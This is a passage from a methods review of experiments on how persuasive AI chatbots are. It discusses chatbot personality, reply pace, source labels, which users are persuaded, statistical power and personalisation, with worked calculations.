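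The eight versions did not differ significantly in how much people gave (p = 0.07). People tended to give more to pessimistic versions than to optimistic ones, but the difference was small and only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Authority and reasoning style had no detectable effect.

Personality had clearer effects on how people saw the chatbot and how they felt:

| Feature | Effect on perceptions and mood |
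|---|---|
| Pessimistic rather than optimistic | Trust −0.22 points, competence −0.37, user's own mood −1.85 |
| Rational rather than emotional | Competence +0.36, perceived risk −0.41 |
| Submissive rather than authoritative | Benevolence +0.21 (borderline) |

The chatbot's personality could still affect donations. With about 45 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.6 standard deviations between two versions, or about 0.3 between all the optimistic and all the pessimistic ones. Many persuasive effects are smaller than either threshold. Genç and colleagues also had no control group, so they could measure only differences between personalities, not the persuasive effect of each one.

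The prompts changed what the chatbots said as well as their tone. They told pessimistic chatbots to focus on loss and death and never mention hope, while optimistic ones told success stories. Rational chatbots cited statistics, and emotional ones told personal stories. If pessimism did raise donations, the cause could be the bleak facts rather than the gloomy tone.

Byeon and colleagues controlled the content better but measured a different outcome, how credible people found the information. They had GPT-4 rewrite answers to three everyday questions, such as how to make garlic lemon spaghetti, to express more or less of a personality trait, then showed the answers to 190 people. People found the information more credible when the chatbot seemed conscientious or agreeable, and less credible when it seemed extraverted or neurotic. The answers weren't meant to change anyone's mind, so the experiment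 doesn't show which of these personalities would be the most persuasive.

### Length and speed of replies

The best evidence on pace comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first three, an AI or a human persuader argued by text for one of ten UK policies. The opinion scale and control group were much like those in the earlier British experiments, and the AI used the same information prompt.

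The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect, pp | AI's lead, pp (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
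| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from their own experiment, while its other leads are based on its average across three experiments. In the first experiment alone, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 percentage points.

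During the coaching, 43 debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them talk to the AI, see how much each of their own conversations had changed opinions, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message, but their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage points (−0.5 to 2.5), which was not statistically significant.

The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that wrote short messages and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one.

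Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers changed the requested length every day:

New target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the average message length the researchers wanted, p is the share of the planned conversations already collected, and M is the AI's average message length so far. Suppose the researchers want an average of 51 words, and the AI's messages averaged 60 (an invented figure) in the first half of the conversations. The new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. In the experiment, the AI's messages averaged 55 words.

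At this pace, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 pp (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). This is good evidence of a near tie, because the interval rules out a gap of 2 pp in either direction. The unrestricted AI beat the slow, brief one by 4.2 pp (2.8 to 5.5), although people exchanged about as many messages with each.

The experiment can't show whether message length or reply speed made the difference, because the researchers changed both together. To separate them, they would also need an AI that writes long messages slowly and one that writes short messages immediately. People who talked to the restricted AI spent about ten minutes in total waiting for replies and rated the conversation 6.4 points less enjoyable out of 100, so some of them may have lost interest.

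The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points each. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it delivers. But volume can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation and were just as persuasive as the restricted AI. The human persuaders were also slow partly because the website stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer.

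**Models and donations.** The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The headline results combine them, and the tests compare AI with people, not the models with each other. Hackenburg and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 "the consistently best-performing model", so they used only that model in the fourth experiment.

In that experiment, people talked either to Claude or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had worked for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is fairly precise (11.3 to 18.1), but the claim that AI was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect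 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The researchers did not slow Claude down, so nobody knows whether its advantage in raising money also depends on pace.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers resurveyed participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. After four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

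### Whether users think they are talking to an AI

Researchers can test the effect of perceived identity without changing any of the words, by changing only what they tell people about the source. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot, and others believed they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial position.

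When people thought their partner was an AI, they argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino suggests that people see little point in arguing with something whose mind they can't change. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many described its opinions as fixed in advance or not real opinions. Tomaino gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how much they would matter in a comparison of chatbots.

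Other researchers have found no effect of the label. Cheng and colleagues told 801 people that identical replies about a personal dispute came from either an AI or a person. The label made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) state their finding in their title, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. In both studies people read a text and had no partner to argue with, so the reluctance to argue that Tomaino describes could not have affected the results.

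That can't explain every difference, because some studies found the opposite. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human. The review also reports Ji and Zhang's finding that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. People may care more about who is speaking when the topic is a disputed medical fact than when it is the best time to exercise, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

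Labels on AI-generated images, by contrast, reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. An image serves as evidence that something happened, and people learn from the label that this evidence is artificial, whereas an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether they were talking to an AI or a human expert, so people's guesses could also have affected the comparison between the two. People rated the slow, brief AI as more human than the fast one, by 7.5 points out of 100. If people argue less with an AI, the slow, brief version may have been less persuasive partly because fewer people realised it was an AI.

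### Mistaking a liked or trusted style for a persuasive one

Surveys of users are much cheaper than persuasion experiments, so it is tempting to ask people which chatbot they liked or trusted and assume that it was also the most persuasive. The donation data from Genç and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Across all participants, each extra point of trust in the chatbot went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. Pessimistic chatbots scored 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 lower on competence, so one would expect them to receive less:

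0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92 ≈ €0.55

Instead, people tended to give them more. Trust correlated with donations, but the correlation didn't predict what happened when the researchers changed the chatbot's style. People who care about wildlife may both trust a wildlife charity's chatbot and give generously, whatever its style.

Being persuaded can also raise the ratings people give afterwards. Participants rated Claude above the professional canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them, but Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

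How much people like a chatbot does not reliably predict whether they will come back to it. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports a month-long AISI experiment in which 3,500 people talked to chatbots that sought a personal relationship with them to varying degrees. Over time, people wanted more of the AI's company but enjoyed it less.

The sycophantic chatbots that Cheng and colleagues tested were both more trusted and more influential than the disapproving ones. But the two kinds of chatbot also said different things, so the extra trust may not have caused the extra influence. The label experiment is a cleaner test because only the stated source varied. People placed 1.09 points more moral trust, on a seven-point scale, in replies they believed came from a person than in identical replies labelled as coming from an "AI", but the more trusted replies did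 not influence their judgment more.

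## Finding which users are persuaded more

An average persuasive effect can hide large differences between people. A moderator is a characteristic of the user or the setting that makes the effect larger or smaller. Researchers have looked for moderators in people's earlier opinions, politics, personality, trust in AI and knowledge of it. Many published findings, however, show only which people changed their answers most during a study, and these may not be the people the chatbot influenced most.

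### Changing one's answer and being persuaded

To find out whose answers the chatbot changes most, researchers need to compare treated and control participants within each group of people, because some groups would have changed their answers more than others anyway.

One reason is regression to the mean. Every answer is partly chance, such as a passing mood or a slip of the slider. People who give a very low answer include many whose answer happened to fall below their usual view, so their next answer will tend to be closer to the average. If the average and spread of opinion stay the same, and two answers from the same person correlate at r, then:

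Expected second answer = average + r × (first answer − average)

If the average answer is 50 and people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, people who first answered 20 will average 26 the second time, and people who first answered 80 will average 74. The invented example below adds a chatbot that argues for a policy and has the same effect on everyone.

| First answer | Second answer, control group | Second answer, chatbot group | Change in the chatbot group | Persuasive effect, pp |
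|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 | 34 | +14 | 8 |
| 50 | 50 | 58 | +8 | 8 |
| 80 | 74 | 82 | +2 | 8 |

Without the control group, opponents of the policy would seem seven times as easy to persuade as its supporters.

If the chatbot argues against each participant's own view, regression to the mean looks like persuasion, whichever side the participant started on. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) used this design with 3,208 Americans. Participants who received no warning about AI persuasion moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's side, but the researchers note that this change is not a clean causal estimate of persuasion. They could cleanly estimate the warning's effect because they randomly chose who saw it.

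Ceiling effects are a separate problem. Someone who already rates a policy at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, however good the argument. A control group doesn't solve this, because the ceiling limits the persuasive effect itself. Researchers can instead choose issues on which few people start near the end of the scale. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the ten issues in their first round partly because public support for them was moderate.

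### Prior opinion

In the British conversations, the average effect of 9.4 pp rose to 15.2 pp among participants who disagreed at the start. Both figures are relative to a control group, so regression to the mean can't explain the difference. The overall figure averages the people who disagreed with everyone else. If half the participants had disagreed, which is an invented share, the effect on the other half would have been:

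(9.4 − 0.5 × 15.2) / 0.5 = 3.6 pp

Opponents of a policy have more room to move on the scale, and they may have heard fewer of the arguments for it, so greater persuasion among them doesn't show that they are more open-minded.

The basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues helps to distinguish having room to move on the scale from being open to persuasion. The chatbot argued against each participant's own view, so people with the strongest views had the most room to move. In the single open conversation, they moved slightly less than others. The effect averaged 0.36 standard deviations and shrank by 0.078 (SE 0.039) for each point between a person's view and the middle of the five-point scale. The analysis was unplanned, and the pattern was no longer significant when the researchers left out neutral participants (p = 0.15). Disagreement may therefore make people easier to persuade on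 average, but stronger disagreement may not make them easier still.

The mix of opinions in a sample can make equally persuasive chatbots seem to differ. Suppose a chatbot's effect is 15.2 pp on opponents and 3.6 pp on everyone else. Its average effect would be 11.7 pp in a sample with 70% opponents and 7.1 pp in one with 30%. The 4.6 pp difference is larger than Claude Sonnet 4's lead over Grok 4. Studies are easier to compare if they report the effect on opponents separately.

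### Political side

Chen and colleagues found a large difference between political sides in their second American experiment, which covered the minimum wage and in-state tuition for illegal immigrants. The table gives the yes/no effects in percentage points. The standard errors in the last column treat the two effects as independent.

| Model | Opponents moved towards support | Supporters moved towards opposition | Difference (SE) |
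|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 (7.2) |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 | 9.0 (3.3) |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 11.2 (6.5) |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 | 9.0 (3.9) |

Support for both policies is the more Democratic position, so all four models were about twice as effective in the Democratic direction. But the chatbot always argued against the participant's view, so the researchers did not randomly assign the direction. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the argument's direction from the effect of the kind of person who heard it.

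Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations. The models may argue better for Democratic positions, people with conservative positions may be easier to persuade, or the conservatives who take surveys on Prolific may be unusual. The result could also be specific to these two issues. Another possibility is that opponents held their views less firmly than supporters, so a small shift in opinion led more of them to change their yes/no answers.

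The basic income experiment found the opposite pattern. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22. The difference of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.06, estimated from the overall standard error and the number of people on each side, so it is unlikely to be chance, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Basic income has some appeal in both American parties, but supporting it is usually the more left-wing position, so chatbots are not always more persuasive in the left-wing direction.

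The pattern reversed again when the chatbot argued covertly over eight weeks. Opponents moved by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters by 0.022. Velez and colleagues found that arguments for basic income were easier to work into a conversation than arguments against it. People whose chatbot favoured the policy averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for people whose chatbot opposed it. Some of the apparent difference between political sides may therefore reflect how much persuasion each side received.

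A fairer test would randomly assign which side the model argues among people with similar views. Orchinik and Rand did this for participants who started between 40 and 60 on the scale, and so had room to move either way. This could show whether a model argues better for one side, but only among people near the middle.

### Personality and trust in language models

In the Talk2AI study, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with a chatbot in spring 2025. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or a Mistral model, and gave them one topic for all four weeks: climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. The results paper identifies the Mistral model as the small "Mistral 8b", but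 *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), which describes the dataset, calls it Mistral Large.

Before each conversation, participants answered questions about their personality and their trust in language models. Afterwards, they rated how much the conversation had changed their views, on a scale up to 100. People who trusted language models more reported more change, and this was the strongest link. People also reported more change if they were more agreeable or extraverted, or had a greater need for cognition, meaning that they enjoyed effortful thinking.

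The title claims that chatbots can persuade only susceptible people, but the study can't show this because it had no control group. It shows which people said they had changed, and there are several other possible reasons for the link with trust:

- Some people give high ratings to everything, which would produce a correlation between trust and reported change even if nobody's opinion moved.
- The researchers measured trust again each week, so a conversation that impressed someone could have raised their trust before the next one.
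- Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, and those who stayed may have been unusually receptive to chatbots.

The task also differed from a persuasion experiment. Participants began by writing at least 50 words about their own position, and the website suggested ways to challenge the chatbot. The model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments, keep its replies to about 100 words and never allow a change of subject, but they gave it no position to argue for. A rating of 60 therefore shows how strongly someone felt influenced but not in which direction. Participants also remained strongly attached to their initial arguments, and Carrillo and colleagues recommend treating the ratings as a measure of how influenced people felt, not as a direct measure of lasting change.

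A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, accounted for 34% of the variation in ratings of opinion change (R² = 0.34). Its typical prediction error was 25 points, compared with about 31 points for always guessing the average rating, so knowing a person's traits and details of the conversation helped only moderately. The measured predictors in a more conventional regression accounted for 17% of the variation. Neither figure is the share of persuasion that traits explain, because the ratings of opinion change were not a persuasive effect.

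When Carrillo and colleagues fitted the regression separately for each model, R² for opinion change was 0.254 for GPT-4o, 0.260 for Claude, 0.227 for DeepSeek and 0.255 for Mistral. They take the variation in their results across models and topics as evidence that persuasiveness depends on the combination of model, user and topic. But these four values are close together, though different traits could predict opinion change for each model even when R² is similar. All four are higher than the 0.174 for the full sample, probably in part because a regression with many predictors fits a small group too closely.

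A direct test would compare the gap between trusting and distrusting users across models, for example between Claude and GPT-4o. This test needs no control group, because the researchers randomly assigned people to models, so any change that would have happened anyway cancels out. It does require that similar people dropped out of each model's group. The published R² values cannot replace this test.

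Velez and colleagues used a control group to test whether trust changes how much a chatbot persuades people. They measured participants' trust in the chatbot service before the eight weeks of covert persuasion. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the service and 0.021 among those who didn't, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −0.05 to 0.13, so trust could have made no difference, or one several times as large as the average effect of 0.034.

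### AI knowledge, AI experience and trust in science

In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified food with DeepSeek V3. Their average attitude toward it rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. Everyone talked to the chatbot, including the "control" group, whose chatbot had no information about the user. The results on traits therefore show which users changed most, but can't establish which users the chatbot influenced most.

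Xi and colleagues separately analysed the 556 participants who saw these foods as risky. The table shows how their attitudes varied with each extra point on three seven-point scales, on which participants rated their own traits.

| Trait | Difference in starting attitude | Difference in attitude change (SE) |
|---|---|---|
| AI knowledge | −0.52 | +0.17 (0.08) |
| AI experience | +0.64 | −0.22 (0.08) |
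| Trust in science | +0.15 | −0.03 (0.05) |

People with more AI knowledge were persuaded more, and people with more AI experience were persuaded less. According to the paper's abstract, trust in science also reduced persuasion in this group, but the estimate is close to zero (p = 0.54). Trust was linked to less persuasion among the 257 people who were less worried about the risks (−0.17, p = 0.01).

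Xi and colleagues suggest that understanding AI makes people more receptive, while using it often exposes them to its mistakes. A simpler explanation is that people who began with a lower opinion of these foods may have had more to learn from the conversation, in which case the traits may only indicate where people started. In every row of the first two columns of numbers, the trait that went with a more favourable starting attitude went with a smaller change. The same is true of all three traits among the less worried participants and in the whole sample.

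The opposite results for AI knowledge and AI experience also depend on the analysis, which estimates each one's link with persuasion while holding the other constant. People who know more about AI have usually used it more, so these estimates rely on the smaller number of people who have much of one and little of the other. The results don't show that AI experts in general are easier to persuade.

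Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with a language model. The conversations moved people's views 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position on average. Familiarity with language models, news consumption and interest in politics did not detectably change the effect. However, the average effect is so small that even a trait that changed it considerably would be hard to detect.

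### What users think a chatbot is

Questions about AI knowledge miss some of what people believe about a chatbot. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that the same reply may sound like expert knowledge to one user and like a scripted corporate message to another. They base much of this argument on conversations with DebunkBot, a chatbot that other researchers instructed to talk people out of conspiracy theories.

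Some participants resisted DebunkBot because they thought it was naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another said it couldn't recognise nuance and would believe whatever people told it. Researchers usually expect a chatbot to become more persuasive when people attribute human qualities to it, but Wardle and colleagues point out that gullibility is a human quality too. Other users thought liberals had programmed all chatbots, or saw no point in arguing with a computer.

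In these conversations, people explained why they resisted, but their explanations may not be the cause. Someone who strongly believes a conspiracy theory may call the chatbot naive because it disagrees. Wardle and colleagues recommend asking people what they think of the chatbot before the conversation as well as during it. Even then, people who expect a chatbot to be biased will differ from other people in many ways. Randomly changing what people believe about the chatbot avoids this problem.

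Orchinik and Rand told some participants that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present information selectively. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one experiment and one of fifteen other political topics with Grok 4.5 in the other. The warning reduced how far participants moved towards the chatbot's side by 48% (95% interval 37 to 60). Also telling them which side the chatbot would take made no significant further difference.

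The warning did not detectably reduce participants' general trust in generative AI (estimated change −0.8 points out of 100, interval −2.4 to 0.7). People seem to have become more careful about this conversation but not much more suspicious of AI as a whole. A survey that measures only general trust could therefore miss a belief that strongly affects persuasion.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) changed a more specific belief. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists about an issue such as rent control, and GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the other party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

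On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the original view fell by 1.20 points among people who got no message and by 0.86 points among those who got this one, a drop 28% smaller (16% to 40%). The message also led people to write more and argue back more. It worked about equally well for Democrats and Republicans, and there was no evidence that its effect depended on trust in AI or self-rated knowledge of the topic. These last two results are about how people responded to the message, so they don't show whether trusting or knowledgeable people are easier for the chatbot to persuade.

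The message probably prevented more than 28% of the persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people because they agreed with a particular statement, so some of the 1.20-point fall must be regression to the mean. If regression accounted for a hypothetical 0.20 points, the chatbot would have caused a fall of only 1.00 point, and the 0.34 points that the message prevented would be 34% of the chatbot's effect.

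### How many participants a moderator requires

Detecting a difference between two groups of users takes far more people than detecting an average effect. Suppose that N people take part, half of them in the treatment group, and that individual opinions have a standard deviation of σ. The overall effect is a difference between two averages of N/2 people each:

SE of the overall effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

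Now suppose that half the participants trust AI and half don't, with equal numbers of each in the treatment and control groups. Comparing the chatbot's effect on the two kinds of people involves four averages, each from only N/4 people:

SE of the difference = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

When users are split into two equal-sized groups, the standard error of the difference in persuasion between the groups is twice that of the overall effect. The difference is usually also smaller than the overall effect. If it is half as large, the standard error must shrink to a quarter of its value for the test to be equally sensitive. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, this takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

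As in the shopping experiment, an 80% chance of detection requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a 2-point difference between groups requires:

2 = 2.8 × (4 × 25)/√N

N = (2.8 × 100 / 2)² = 19,600 people

By the same method, detecting an overall effect of 4 points requires only 1,225 people. The table shows how many people are needed to detect other differences between two groups of equal size.

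| True difference between groups | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 19,600 |
| 4 points | 4,900 |
| 8 points | 1,225 |
| 10 points | 784 |

Adjusting for earlier opinions can considerably reduce the number of people needed. If opinions before and after the experiment correlate at 0.8 within each group, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance, and detecting the 2-point difference takes about 7,100 people. Unequal groups increase the number needed, which rises from 19,600 to about 30,600 without the adjustment if only one person in five has the trait.

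Aldahoul and colleagues found a 3.5-point effect in their experiment. A study would need about 25,600 people to detect a moderator that changed this effect by half, or 1.75 points, assuming a standard deviation of 25 and no adjustment.

Testing whether a trait matters more for one model than for another also requires a large sample. Talk2AI had roughly 190 people per model, and its ratings of opinion change had a standard deviation of about 31 points. If researchers compared two models by splitting the users of each into a high-trust and a low-trust half, the gap between the halves would have to differ between the models by about 18 points for an 80% chance of detection from a single week's conversation. Averaging each person's four ratings would lower this threshold, but the study could still miss large differences.

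Testing many traits, like comparing many pairs of models, also produces false alarms. If 17 independent traits have no effect on persuasion and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58%. Velez and colleagues chose 17 subgroups in advance and adjusted for the number of tests. The estimated effect was larger among the heaviest users of their service and among people with moderate prior AI use, but most differences between subgroups were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

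## Testing whether fitting the message to the user helps

If different people respond to different arguments, a chatbot should be more persuasive when it chooses its arguments for each user. Researchers call this personalisation, but they use the word for three things: answering what the user has just said, using data about the user, and giving the chatbot a personality or opinions like the user's. Testing each one requires a different comparison condition. The most widely quoted figure in favour of personalisation, an 81.2% rise in the odds of agreement, comes from comparing a chatbot that had personal data with human opponents who had none, so it doesn't show how much of the rise was due to the data.

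### What to compare personalisation with

Any chatbot in a conversation fits its replies to the user's last message. To measure how much this adds to persuasion, researchers would need to compare it with a conversation of the same length in which the replies ignore what the user writes, such as replies the chatbot wrote for somebody else. A single written message is a poor comparison, because people in a conversation also spend longer on the issue and probably see more arguments.

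When the chatbot has data about the user, such as age or party, the right comparison is the same model arguing the same case without the data. The instructions also need care, because a model with personal data is usually told to use it. *Tailored to you* happens to show that this instruction can have its own effect. One of its chatbots was told how to use memories of earlier conversations to personalise its advice. It had no memories to use on the first day, but its users afterwards reported following less of its advice than users of the ordinary chatbot did, by 0.35 standard deviations.

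Researchers could keep the instruction constant by giving the chatbot another person's data, but wrong data can make the message less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared donation appeals personalised for the reader, appeals personalised for someone else, and generic ones. Appeals personalised for someone else did worst in both studies, and those personalised for the reader beat the generic ones only in the second. Comparing just the two personalised versions would have suggested that personalisation helped in both studies.

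Researchers can test whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it resembles its user by assigning its personality and opinions at random, then comparing users who got a match with users who didn't. This works well for personality but is harder for opinions, because a chatbot that shares the user's opinion also argues for a different conclusion from one that doesn't.

### GPT-4 with personal data against human opponents

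The main evidence for a large effect comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2023 and April 2024, 900 Americans held ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Researchers randomly assigned each participant a side to argue and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents also received the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation of the person they were debating. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

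The table compares three kinds of opponent with a human who had no data. The outcome is the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

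Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an 81.2% rise in the odds is a smaller rise in the probability. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of people agree with their opponent after debating a human. The odds of agreeing are then 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 0.78, which is a probability of 44%, a rise of 14 percentage points.

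Salvi and colleagues also express the result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time when the two opponents were not equally persuasive. This figure restates the same odds:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

Roughly, the figure compares pairs of people who started with the same opinion, one of whom debated GPT-4 with personal data and the other a human. Among pairs who ended at different levels of agreement, the person who debated GPT-4 ended up closer to their opponent's side 64.4% of the time. The comparison is between different people because no participant debated both kinds of opponent.

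In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with data beat human opponents by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 points out of 100 (3 to 15). Participants had to argue for the side they were given, and in every group except the one that debated GPT-4 with data, they tended to move towards that side. Some of GPT-4's advantage may therefore have come from stopping people from persuading themselves, and it may have moved them less than 9 points towards its own side.

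The way to test what the data added is to compare GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04) because of a calculation error, which the researchers fixed in an *Author Correction* (2026). The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07). The corrected article states that this comparison can't establish that personalisation gives GPT-4 an additional advantage.

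A non-significant result from this experiment is weak evidence either way because only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. Judging by the width of the interval, the data would have had to raise the odds by about 84% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, still mistakenly cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data. It uses personalised texts for every model it tests and a neutral text for the control group, so its results can't show whether personalisation helped.

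GPT-4 is also several generations old, and Salvi and colleagues told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Even a significant result would be weak evidence of how a current model uses personal data in an ordinary conversation.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested messages that ChatGPT wrote to suit people's psychological profiles. Across seven small experiments with 1,788 people in total, these messages had more influence than messages that were not personalised. But the experiments used single messages, and some of the outcomes were ratings of how persuasive or effective a message seemed. A later experiment on matching opinions found that such ratings can move in the opposite direction from actual changes of opinion.

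### The same model with and without personal data

The British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues made the comparison that the debate experiment was too small to settle. They tested three methods:

- **Prompting.** In the first experiment, the chatbot's instructions included the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it.
- **Imitation.** In the second, about half of the successful conversations that the models learned to imitate came with the participant's opinion, reasons and nine other facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how important the issue was to the participant.
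- **Selection.** In the second and third, the model that chose the most promising reply saw the same information in a random half of conversations.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 pp, a gain of about 5%. No personalisation method added more than 1 pp in any experiment. By comparison, a prompt asking for facts and evidence added 2.29 pp to the effect of the plain prompt.

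This estimate is precise enough to rule out a large average benefit from these methods. Knowing about the user may still help, because the unpersonalised chatbots could also learn about the user during the conversation. For example, someone who opposes a policy because of its cost will probably say so in their first reply, so giving the chatbot that reason in advance saves it one turn out of an average of seven.

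Single messages don't give the model this chance to learn, so personal data should matter more there. In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on politics in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's view in one of four ways:

1. a generic message
2. a message tailored to the participant's background, including religion, income, occupation and party
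3. a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
4. a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling, in which it offered no arguments of its own and tried to bring out the participant's own reasons for changing their mind

The researchers predicted that each approach would be more persuasive than the one before, but the first three had similar effects and the motivational interview was often the weakest. Effects were typically between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. The motivational interview was the most tailored to the individual, since all its material came from the participant, but it gave people no new information. Deep canvassing, which also begins by listening, did badly in the British experiments too.

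Both kinds of conversation also used the participant's personal data, so comparing them with the generic message tests conversation and data together. The tailored message is a better comparison for testing conversation alone, but direct argument in conversation did not clearly beat the tailored message either. The researchers calculate that they could have detected differences larger than about 1.5 pp, so a small sample may not fully explain why they did not find the 3 pp advantage that conversation had in Britain. Their conversations and messages lasted from seconds to a few minutes, while the British conversations averaged nine minutes.

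Tailoring may have had so little effect because GPT-4 seems to have made much the same case to everyone in different words. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize the main argument of each message or conversation in one sentence. The summaries of the generic and tailored messages overlapped heavily, even though the messages were worded differently.

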